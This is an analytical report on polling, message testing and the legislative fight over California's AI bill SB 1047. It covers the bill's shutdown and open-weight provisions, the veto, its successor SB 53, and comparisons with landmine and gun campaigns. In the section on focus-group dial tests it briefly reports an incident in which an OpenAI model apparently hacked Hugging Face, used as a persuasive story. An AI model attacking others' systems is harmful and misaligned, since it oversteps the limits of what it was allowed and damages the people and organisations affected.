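| What the bill would do | Make developers "conduct safety tests" and "create liability" for catastrophic harm | "create a new California state regulatory agency" |
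| Who would be affected | "companies that develop advanced AI" | "small startup companies" |
| When they would have to pay | If they "did not take appropriate precautions" | If they "don't implement orders from state bureaucrats" |
| Case in favour | AI could help with cyber attacks and biological weapons | None |
| Case against | Red tape, lost innovation, and harm to small and open-source developers | Companies might leave, "taking investment and jobs away from California" |
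| In favour and against | 59% and 20% | 28% and 46% |

Bold Decision's question is the worse of the two, partly because it is inaccurate. As The American Prospect points out, the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training, which excluded nearly every small start-up. The question also gave no argument for the bill. Respondents had just read in the previous question that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

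AIPI gave both sides' arguments, but its question was not quite neutral either. Few people will oppose making a careless company pay for a catastrophe, and the description left out the new state body that the bill would create. AIPI mentioned open-source developers only in the last of the opponents' arguments and didn't explain why the bill might hurt them, so the 59% in favour may not have weighed the effect on open models.

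Each poll supported its promoter's position. AIPI is an advocacy group and published its own surveys. Rosenblatt does not name a client, but the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the results and defended the question to The American Prospect, saying it was taken from the bill's language on penalties. The Chamber was therefore probably the client, though neither source says who paid. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, had commissioned a poll in May that found 77% support, more than any AIPI poll found.

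The bill's author, Scott Wiener, called Bold Decision's question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen. A push poll is campaigning disguised as a survey, and it reaches far more people than a sample requires. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 people, so "leading question" is more accurate. A Democratic strategist told the Prospect it was surprising that only 46% were opposed after such a question.

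The samples differed as well as the wording. Bold Decision interviewed people likely to vote that November, while AIPI described its respondents as Californians in July and as California voters in August. The answer options also differed, with Bold Decision offering "neutral" and AIPI offering "not sure". Given the margins of error that the two pollsters reported, chance alone could explain a difference of about 10 points in net support. Most of the 58-point difference therefore comes from the wording, the earlier questions and the choice of respondents, but the polls don't show how much each contributed.

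AIPI's own polls suggest that wording does not explain every difference between polls. Between July and early August, support for four parts of the bill rose by nine or ten points each, including a rise from 73% to 82% for emergency shutdown. Public opinion seldom rises so evenly across four provisions in four weeks, so a difference in the sample or in how many people chose "not sure" seems a likelier explanation.

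Even within the July poll, the answers varied with the question. When people first read the arguments and judged the bill, 22% weren't sure. Later in the survey, AIPI set out the arguments again and asked how state representatives should vote. 38% weren't sure, 47% wanted a vote in favour, and 15% wanted a vote against. Some people may have liked the bill but hesitated to instruct a legislator, and others may never have had a firm opinion.

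### A question that both sides helped to write

After critics complained about AIPI's polls, Colson wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation who was then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. They surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September 2024. The poll first gave the full name of the bill, SB 1047, and its provisions, including a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' case, followed by the supporters'. According to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

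The new poll found net support of 37 points, close to AIPI's 39 in July and 40 in August. This is the best evidence that a majority of Californians would support the bill after a short, fair description, because a critic helped write it. The poll doesn't settle whether the samples were representative, since it used online panels and weighting much like those in AIPI's earlier polls.

The opponents' case now centred on open models. Respondents read that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by "harming open-source AI", which opponents considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. This made the argument more strongly than a passing reference to open-source developers, and support hardly changed. But the question gave reasons to value open-source AI without defining it. Many respondents may be unable to follow such a question, even if experts would find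 it fair.

Asked in another item which of two things worried them more, 54% of voters chose bad actors using AI and 31% chose the concentration of power in large technology companies and closed-source models. This was the closest any of these polls came to the actual debate over open release. The margin was 23 points, compared with 43 a year earlier, when AIPI set bad actors against "benefits for everyone". The comparison is loose because one survey was national and the other Californian, but it suggests that opponents do better when they raise a fear of their own than when they promise benefits.

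The names of the bill's supporters and opponents also seem to have influenced voters. When Colson and Ball asked voters to choose between the two sides' arguments, 54% agreed with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they listed who was on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. The supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former speaker of the House. The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 18 among Democrats, but only from 11 to 9 among Republicans. The accompanying arguments changed too, but the results are consistent with Democrats who were unsure about the bill following Pelosi.

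Poll results that seem to contradict each other can both be right. Rosenblatt reported that 51% of voters preferred to leave AI safety policy to the federal government and 25% to the state. In the collaborative poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted only federal rules. Many people may prefer a national law but accept a state one in the meantime. Campaigns on either side could quote one of these results and leave out the other.

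### Changing the words or the alternative

To measure the effect of wording, a pollster has to give different versions of a question to random groups from the same sample. Polling on the six-month pause in AI development that an open letter proposed in 2023 is a good example. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% supported it.

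The introduction about the technology leaders made almost no difference to support when the company divided a new sample into three groups later that month. Support was 58% among people who saw only the question, 61% among those who also read the introduction, and 60% among those who read arguments on both sides. Support in the earlier sample, which read the same introduction, was 69%, so the choice of respondents may have mattered more than the wording.

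Wording perhaps mattered less here than for SB 1047 because people already know what a pause is, and "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" gives them most of what they need to know. Respondents who don't know a bill have only the pollster's description to go on. This fits Holly Elmore's view that "Pause AI" is the easier message to get across, although a stable percentage doesn't show that everyone had the same pause in mind.

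In AIPI's June 2026 survey, support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight differently worded questions, and oversight led by at least five to two on each. Support was highest when respondents chose between no regulation and safety guardrails, with a description of the guardrails that mentioned preventing bioweapons. It was lowest on a question about government testing for national security risks, which included critics' concern that testing would give the government too much influence over private companies.

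The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) says it used "split-sample experiments", in which random groups saw different versions, but the published questions don't confirm this for the eight framings. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the number of respondents beside questions that only some people answered, but not beside any of these eight, so it seems that everyone answered all of them, one after another. The policies also differed from question to question, and included voluntary testing, a formal review and mandatory standards. The 19-point range therefore doesn't measure how wording affects support for a single policy, but it does show broad support for some kind of oversight.

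The survey contains a better demonstration, in which a ban stayed the same, or almost the same, while the alternative changed.

| Ban that respondents could choose | Support when the alternative was no AI regulation | Support when the alternative was AI guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | 63% | 21% |
| Building new data centres in the respondent's community | 57% | 38% |

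The first ban is close to what PauseAI wants, and either figure could appear in a headline. Respondents were probably sincere in both cases. Most people prefer guardrails to a ban, and a ban to nothing. Answers to a question about open weights would also depend on the alternative offered. People might reject "anyone can download it" when the alternative is "only approved researchers can", and accept it when the alternative is "only three companies can".

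### What message tests measure

Message tests measure which of several wordings people like best. Campaigns often use them to choose a slogan. Recent message tests on AI have come mainly from groups that want people to worry more about it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. The study came from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks, and had co-authors from Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Three messages addressed each of six themes: children, extinction and similar "existential" risks, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. The study used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which each person saw 15 randomly chosen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

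A simple way to score such a test is to take the number of times people chose a message as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message appears 1,000 times and people choose it as best 400 times and as worst 150 times, it scores 0.25. Every set has one best and one worst, so the scores average zero across the test. Some of the 18 messages would therefore score above zero and others below it, whether all of them were inspiring or all were useless.

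Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigns should concentrate on jobs and children because people respond to dangers they can imagine in their own lives. The ranking supports this as far as preference goes, but nobody in the test signed a petition, and there was no control group that saw no message. The focus groups also showed a serious problem with using jobs to mobilise people. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs, but they rarely connected this to politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

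Individual messages also affected the theme scores. The average for mental health was low largely because of one sentence: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme scored about zero. Each theme had only three messages, so the low score for existential risk could partly reflect three weak sentences, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme did badly in almost every demographic group.

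Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to the worry about open weights, did modestly well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. None of the six themes was about who can download a model. Messages about jobs may do little for a campaign against open release, because an employer can replace staff with a closed model just as easily.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, tested real quotations on almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against blocking state AI laws. They removed the speakers' names and randomised the order. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for developers to "cultivate moral discernment". Thirty-two percent agreed and 31% disagreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that the "development and proliferation of AI" is a moral obligation.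 The Meta protesters had used "proliferation" as a warning, but this result is weak evidence of how people react to the word, because Andreessen also called AI possibly the best thing civilisation has created, and people may have objected to that.

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which they gave each person a randomly chosen combination of a candidate's party and position on AI, and asked whether it made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. The other positions concerned state regulation and power for data centres, so this experiment didn't cover open models either.

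### A story that changed minds

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how much they liked what they were hearing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name the sponsor or give the number of participants.

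In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that future dangers no longer seemed far-fetched.

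The result is plausible, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced "AI is making people dumber" with "AI is dehumanizing" and added an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Without random assignment, we can't tell how much of the result came from the Hugging Face story. Focus groups are better for generating message ideas than for measuring a message's effect.

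The story also has a drawback for a campaign about open weights, because OpenAI's model was closed and Hugging Face defended itself with an open-weight one. Someone who learns the full story might reasonably conclude that open models are part of the solution. The story supports the case for better security and testing for all powerful AI, but if a campaign used it to argue against open release in particular, opponents could respond by citing these facts.

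Participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and conservatives liked these better than "more regulation" in general. One policy would require companies to have a "kill switch". As with the off switch in AIPI's survey, people could approve of this without thinking about open models. Engagious also tested an opposing script about the gains AI would bring in health, food production and the economy, and participants found it weak. Zuckerberg's argument that open models keep a few companies from controlling AI isn't among the arguments listed, and it might have done better.

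None of these message tests compared open models with closed ones or measured what people had understood. Someone can find a message compelling because it sounds urgent, blames a company they dislike, or appears beside three duller ones. A campaign could learn more by showing the message to a random half of its respondents, then asking everyone whether the company that made a model can still switch it off once people have downloaded it. If those who saw the message do no better than those who didn't, it hasn't explained the distinction.

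## How did the open-model question shape the fight over California's SB 1047?

Poll respondents judged SB 1047 from a few sentences of description, while companies and legislators argued over a legal text that kept changing. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes, such as a biological weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions from June to August alone, so a claim about the bill's effect on open models could be right in April but wrong by August.

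### Which copies a developer had to be able to stop

The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It also covered models trained with fewer if they could match the performance that 10^26 calculations would have produced in 2024. This version set no minimum training cost. Since developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given performance, the second test would probably have covered smaller companies eventually.

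The bill required developers of these "covered models" to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The April version defined this as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the possession "of a person", which meant almost any individual, company or group outside government. Read literally, this required Meta to be able to switch off a copy on a stranger's computer, which nobody can do with published weights. To avoid the requirement, a developer generally had to rule out dangerous capabilities, including any that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

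The 5 June version narrowed the duty to machines held by the developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. It also exempted models supplied under a licence that "was not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", which seems to mean weights that anyone may download after accepting the terms. The California Chamber of Commerce reasonably complained that the exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

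Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed simpler wording in their analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The wording limited the shutdown of derivatives to those "controlled by a developer". The staff assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". Both houses passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), at the end of August. It applied the condition of developer control to the original model as well.

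| | 16 April | 5 June | Committee text, June | Final bill, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | As on 5 June | As on 5 June |
| What the developer must be able to shut down | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Copies held by the developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licences | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | The model and derivatives, if the developer controls them |
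| When responsibility for a fine-tuned copy passes to whoever fine-tuned it | Never | After fine-tuning with over 25% of the original computing | After fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations | After the same amount, if it also costs over $10 million |

### The duty that remained

After June, the shutdown requirement was hardly a problem for open models, but the bill's safeguard requirements still were. Before releasing a model, a developer had to take reasonable care to put in safeguards against "critical harm", the bill's term for the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. In the final bill, these duties extended to derivatives, whether or not the developer controlled them. Derivatives included exact copies and copies from which someone had removed the safeguards.

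Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model that refuses to help with biological weapons, but tests show that the model gives serious help once someone removes the refusals. The company might still be able to offer the model through an API, where it can filter requests and ban users. Publishing the weights lawfully would be much harder, even without a kill switch requirement, because anyone could then produce the dangerous version.

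The June amendments strengthened this duty while relaxing the other one. Before the amendments, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, wording that the committee's staff thought might only require them to try not to. The amendments prohibited such releases outright.

The staff also doubted that a developer could answer for everything others did by fine-tuning its model. Their analysis compares the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations with leaked figures for GPT-4, which they warned might be unreliable. OpenAI had apparently trained that model on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, but about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, 65 million times fewer, could begin to change a model's behaviour. Someone could therefore alter a model substantially and still be far below the threshold for taking over responsibility for it.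 "It is not clear that this is possible," the staff wrote of guaranteeing safety over such a range, and they proposed letting a regulator adjust the threshold from 2027.

Read literally, the final definition counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, because the bill required developers' tests to assess the risks of later modifications in general, including fine-tuning.

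### The kill switch

Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, organised a letter against the bill that roughly 140 AI start-ups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The letter claimed that the bill's "kill switch" would affect open-source development. On 1 July, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the phrase was "evocative but misleading", because the shutdown requirement would cover only models that developers controlled.

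Wiener was right about the June text. His view that the bill had never required more is harder to accept. He may always have meant "a person" to be the developer, but the April text didn't say so, and a company's lawyers couldn't have relied on his intentions. The kill-switch claim was a fair reading of the April text, but it was out of date by July.

The other firm he was answering was Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI. Its chief legal officer pointed out in a letter of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that the control condition applied to derivatives but not to "a covered model" itself. This was true of the June wording, but it made little difference to open release. The same text classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy downloaded by someone else was already outside the duty. Legislators still added the missing words in August.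 The firm also warned that hackers could exploit kill switches in models. The committee had reworded the definition partly so that developers could build the shutdown into the hardware instead, which would let a company comply by being able to turn off its own servers.

Five days later the claim came from a more surprising opponent, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee. She wrote to Wiener that developers would have to add kill switches and could then turn off their systems at any time (Lofgren, 2024). No entrepreneur, she argued, would build a product on a model whose developer "could pull the plug at any time". This was false of downloaded models under the June text. It is a fair description of closed models, but many entrepreneurs build products on them.

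Lofgren's better objection was that developers would stop releasing open models, because the bill would make the original developer liable when somebody else misused one. She overstated the liability, since the attorney general also had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties under the bill. But those duties did cover what other people might do with a copy of the model. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) corrected her on the kill switch but did not answer this objection.

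### Start-ups and prison

The claim that the bill would burden start-ups had some basis in April, when the bill set no minimum training cost. Wiener then announced a $100 million minimum, and Transformer quoted him as saying, "We're not looking to cover startups". From June the claim was false for nearly all start-ups. Wiener's claim that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups" was slightly too strong, because a few start-ups raise enough money to train a model at that cost.

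Andreessen Horowitz tried to show that many more companies would soon qualify. It wrote in its letter that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and the computing for these three models was for initial training, which had a threshold more than three times as high. The firm also wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", but the bill placed developers' duties only on companies that did the initial training or fine-tuned on a very large scale.

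The firm was right that the June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning and let a regulator change the threshold later. In response, the August amendments set a $10 million minimum that no agency could lower, according to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Start-ups could still suffer indirectly if Meta or another large company stopped publishing models that the start-ups built on.

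Y Combinator's letter also claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". No version of the bill supports this. The April and June texts did require companies to certify facts about their models under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have qualified. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that officers would have to swear to vague judgements about risk and might fear prosecution for leaving something out. The final bill replaced the sworn certificate with an ordinary signed statement. Wiener told Lawfare that the prison claim was "absolutely false" and complained that people kept repeating it.

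### What the supporters left out

Wiener summarized the bill as requiring developers of the largest models to test them for safety before release, as the big companies had already promised to do. He called this a "light touch". The summary was accurate but incomplete from June onwards. He was already using the phrase in an open letter of 20 May (Wiener, 2024), in which he also said he was considering changes to the definitions of covered and derivative models. Those definitions worried open-source developers, so he was calling the bill a "light touch" before its text matched that description.

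The phrase "safety tests" also leaves out what happens when a model fails one. The developer of a closed model can add filters or restrict access and try again, but the developer of an open-weight model might have to keep the weights private. Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the bill "does nothing to stifle the power of open source model development", which is untrue of any model that would be acceptable behind an API but too dangerous to publish. He could have defended that result instead of denying it, because nobody can recall published weights.

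As evidence of goodwill, he cited a new advisory committee that would "advocate for and support" safe open-source development. Andreessen Horowitz saw the committee as a source of extra rules for open models. Neither description was very exact. Under the June text, the committee would have the modest jobs of writing testing guidelines, studying tax credits and advising on future policy.

A press summary of the shutdown duty also omitted its condition about control. The Nation (2024) reported on 15 August that, according to Wiener, the bill's other key provision required developers to be able to shut down a covered model in an emergency. Anyone who read only that summary would reasonably have thought Lofgren was right about kill switches. This was the reporter's paraphrase, so Wiener may have mentioned the condition.

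Dean Ball made the most pointed criticism of the bill's supporters in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. After the August amendments, his post *SB 1047 is Amended* called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models", and he wished its supporters were more transparent about where it was heading. He also credited them with restraint and believed they saw the bill as a bare minimum.

### Whether the argument followed the amendments

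Some people noticed the changes at once. The blogger Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, quoted the new shutdown clause and worked through the 25% rule for fine-tuning. The Chamber of Commerce said in June that the amendments "take important steps in responding to the open-source community", though it still opposed the bill. After Anthropic sent Wiener a letter of concerns, he adopted many of its suggestions, and the company ended up cautiously in favour of the bill.

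Others kept repeating earlier descriptions of the bill. The AI Alliance, a group of developers and companies that favours open AI, had published a statement that the shutdown duty would cover "all derivative models" and that the bill applied to models of "similar performance". Both points match the bill's April text. *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), THE Journal's 19 August article on the amendments, still quoted the statement.

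Meta objected more generally. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, one of its executives wrote to legislators that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". In August, Meta's state policy manager told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company agreed with Wiener's goals and with how he described the bill. But he was still worried about open-source innovation, and he called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix". This is some evidence that Meta's objection was not to how the sponsors worded their message.

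In September an *Open Letter* asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill because it "would stifle open-source AI development". This claim was harder to refute than the one about kill switches. No open model then available was large enough to fall under the bill, and the letter's signatories could only guess how the attorney general would treat a future one. Still, their claim had more truth in it than the kill switch claim, because the bill still included a duty not to release a dangerous model.

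### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention open source, shutdown or start-ups. Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost rather than by actual risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

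Newsom's first reason was that the bill covered only the most expensive models. Opponents, by contrast, had argued for months that it would catch small companies, and Wiener had added the $100 million floor to reassure them. Wiener's office complained that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be true, because a size threshold can miss a dangerous small model and also burden a harmless large one. However, Newsom offered no alternative threshold. He said that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a state law might be justified if it rested on evidence.

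Newsom's emphasis on evidence resembles Lofgren's letter more than anything the start-ups wrote. She had argued that the science of AI safety was too immature for the bill's requirements, and had supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same eight words, though he may have found them elsewhere or matched them by coincidence. His message shared only her argument about evidence and did not mention the kill switch.

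Newsom's veto message may not give all his reasons for rejecting the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). To help design new rules, Newsom chose the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had her own start-up and had written that the bill would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024). He had evidently listened to opponents, but it is unclear from his message whether their fears that the bill would hurt open models influenced him.

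### A successor without the shutdown duty

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which became law that year. Under amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in an emergency, but they would not have to be able to. The committee's analysis called this "a disclosure requirement only", "unlike SB 1047". The amendments also added a minimum annual revenue of $100 million to the definition of a large developer, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

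At that stage, an open-weight developer could have complied by describing what it could do with the copies on its own servers. The change removed the basis for the kill-switch story, which Wiener's explanations had failed to do the year before. Some supporters lost a provision they had wanted, but they lost little on open weights, since the final SB 1047 hadn't required anyone to shut down other people's copies. The success of SB 53 doesn't show that this concession was decisive, because the bill was also weaker in other ways and followed another year of debate.

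### Whether a better message would have helped

The sponsors left room for a simple counter-story, more through the bill's April text than through their slogans. For at least seven weeks, from mid-April to early June, the published bill could be read as requiring anyone who released weights to be able to shut down copies they didn't control, which is impossible. By the time the wording was clear, opponents had a vivid phrase for the old version, "kill switch", and correcting it took a full sentence about who controls which copies.

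But few of the people who repeated the claim in August were confused members of the public. Andreessen Horowitz cited the bill by subsection in its letter, and Lofgren wrote that she had reviewed it carefully. By then, Wiener had explained the shutdown clause publicly and in detail. A clearer leaflet would probably not have persuaded a firm whose lawyers could read the definitions themselves and whose investments gave it reasons to oppose the bill. Andreessen Horowitz had also set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm claimed on the site that the bill would let China take the lead in AI, an argument that doesn't depend on how anyone explains open weights.

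Much of the opposition had little to do with open models. Google and OpenAI, which both opposed the bill, kept their leading models closed. The opponents registered with the Assembly committee in June also included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, which presumably weren't concerned about fine-tuning. Business groups often oppose new state regulation, and these would probably have opposed the bill however it was described.

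The counter-story also failed to persuade most of those who heard it. The Senate passed an early version of the bill 32 to 1, and the bill cleared both houses in August, after the kill-switch claim had been circulating for months. In the poll that a critic of the bill helped write, a majority of likely voters supported it even after reading that it might harm open-source AI. The opponents needed to convince only the governor, who gave different reasons for his veto.

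The case therefore gives little evidence that the sponsors lost because they explained too little to the public. It does suggest that unclear drafting hurt them, and that the later correction persuaded fewer people than it might have because it was incomplete. Wiener could show that nobody would have to shut down other people's copies of a model. Open-source developers who accepted this could still worry that the bill would stop a company from publishing its next model, and it might have, if the model was dangerous enough.

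## Did other campaigns do better with blunt demands or with exact ones?

The sponsors of SB 1047 had a detailed bill and a short description that left part of it out. Campaigners on other subjects have also had to decide how much of a technical distinction to explain and how much to include in the law or promise they sought.

| Campaign | Technical distinction | Public message | Text that followed | What went wrong |
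|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Mines that destroy themselves after a set time, and mines that stay live for decades | Ban landmines | A 1997 treaty against all anti-personnel mines | The United States and Russia stayed out, and five European countries later left |
| Assault weapons | Semi-automatic guns and machine guns | Ban military-style weapons | A 1994 US law against named guns and combinations of features | Manufacturers removed features and kept selling |
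| Nuclear freeze | Weapons activities that outsiders can check, and ones they can't | Freeze the arms race | A non-binding House resolution in 1983 | The Senate rejected a freeze, and new missiles went ahead |
| Cage-free eggs | Small cages, larger cages and barns without cages | Caging hens is cruel | Dated company pledges, and some state laws | Some of the largest grocers fell behind |

### Landmines

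An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes too close, and can do so long after a war has ended. "Smart" mines destroy or deactivate themselves after a set period. According to the Mail & Guardian, supporters argued that armies could use them against an enemy with less danger to civilians afterwards. Campaigners had to decide whether to accept an exemption for them.

Diplomats first tried an exemption. In 1996 they revised an international protocol on mines to require that mines scattered outside marked minefields destroy themselves after thirty days. Sandoz, then a director at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), described the change in *Mine ban a fight of "human compassion"*. The Global Policy Forum points out that armies could therefore drop these "smart" mines from the air outside marked minefields. The rule was technically exact, but it gave armies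 a reason to use smart mines more freely.

In *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004), Human Rights Watch argues against the exemption. It accepts that a smart mine may be safer than an ordinary one, but argues that armies would scatter them in large numbers and that clearing them would cost as much as before. The Independent's editorial *No mines are smart* cites a Red Cross figure that 10% fail to switch off. At that rate, 10,000 scattered mines would leave about 1,000 live ones, and deminers would have to search the whole area to find them.

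The campaigners had a technical answer to a technical argument, and they could give it to diplomats without putting it on a banner. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in October 1992 and grew to over 1,200 organisations. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, credits its success partly to its "clear and consistent message" and partly to the expertise that member groups had gained by working in mined countries. Jody Williams coordinated the campaign and received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, so she is not a neutral judge, but the negotiating record supports her claim about expertise.

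Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe the treaty negotiations, which they attended for the ICRC. The 1996 protocol had covered mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, so a government could claim that a mine with two uses fell outside it. The ICRC and the campaign successfully pressed to have that word removed. Negotiators rejected American exceptions for Korea and for anti-personnel mines packed together with other mines in a single system. They also rejected an Australian exception for mines that could harm only combatants, partly because nobody believed such mines existed. Governments that joined the treaty agreed "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines.

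The slogan "ban landmines" was still broader than the treaty, which doesn't cover anti-tank mines. Nor does it cover the anti-handling devices that protect them, which explode when somebody tampers with the mine. The campaign strongly opposed this gap, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, and American officials complained that other countries had kept their own dangerous anti-tank mines while outlawing safer American systems. Campaigners answered that the treaty allowed only devices that respond to a deliberate act. But some fuzes are so sensitive that a passer-by might set them off, and governments could not agree about those. Goose (2003), in *Article 2 (Legal Interpretation)*, told governments on the campaign's behalf that several states had just rejected an ICRC proposal to address this. Williams called the treaty "remarkably free of loopholes and exceptions" in Santa Clara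 University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*. That is fair by the standards of arms treaties, but the remaining loophole concerned a technical boundary that the slogan ignored.

Refusing to exempt smart mines may have helped keep the United States out of the landmine treaty. From 1998 the United States planned to join by 2006 if it could find alternatives to mines. Human Rights Watch's *Bush Administration Abandons Landmine Ban* (2004) reports that the United States then decided to keep smart mines indefinitely. The Heritage Foundation's *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, written by a critic of the treaty, says that under the new policy American forces would give up all long-lasting mines after 2010. The largest military power thus adopted the distinction that campaigners had rejected. It is unclear whether an exemption would have brought the United States into the treaty,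 since it had asked for other exceptions too, and an exemption would also have been open to every other army.

The recent withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel mines, have little to do with wording. About 162 countries belong to the treaty, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left in 2025 and 2026, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* reports that Poland finished destroying its stockpile in 2016 and now plans to manufacture mines again. In UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, a Polish legislator who understood the ban thought it had become too dangerous to keep, arguing that mines had slowed the Russian advance into Ukraine.

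### Assault weapons

A machine gun keeps firing as long as the shooter holds the trigger, while a semi-automatic gun reloads itself but fires only one shot per pull. Americans have needed a federal permit to own a machine gun since 1934, so the campaign against "assault weapons" that grew in the 1980s concerned semi-automatic guns that looked like military ones.

Josh Sugarmann, who campaigned for gun restrictions, predicted in a 1988 report that assault weapons' menacing looks and the public's confusion would help the campaign, because "anything that looks like a machine gun is assumed to be a machine gun". The report is now available as the Violence Policy Center's *Assault Weapons and Accessories in America*. Reason's *Shooting Blind* quotes the passage to accuse him of counting on that confusion. The accusation seems fair, since he listed the confusion as an advantage and did not propose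 to correct it.

In another chapter of the Violence Policy Center report, however, Sugarmann describes how the confusion that made uninformed people sympathetic was also hurting his side. People who wanted restrictions were using "assault", "paramilitary" and "semi-automatic" as if they meant the same thing, although many hunting rifles are semi-automatic. Partly as a result, state legislators had proposed waiting periods for every semi-automatic gun. A 1988 California bill began as a ban on specific assault weapons, turned into a 15-day wait for all semi-automatics, and failed. The confusion also gave gun owners a reason to mobilise. The National Rifle Association (NRA) put a duck hunter on the cover of its pamphlet about semi-automatics and presented the campaign as a threat to hunters.

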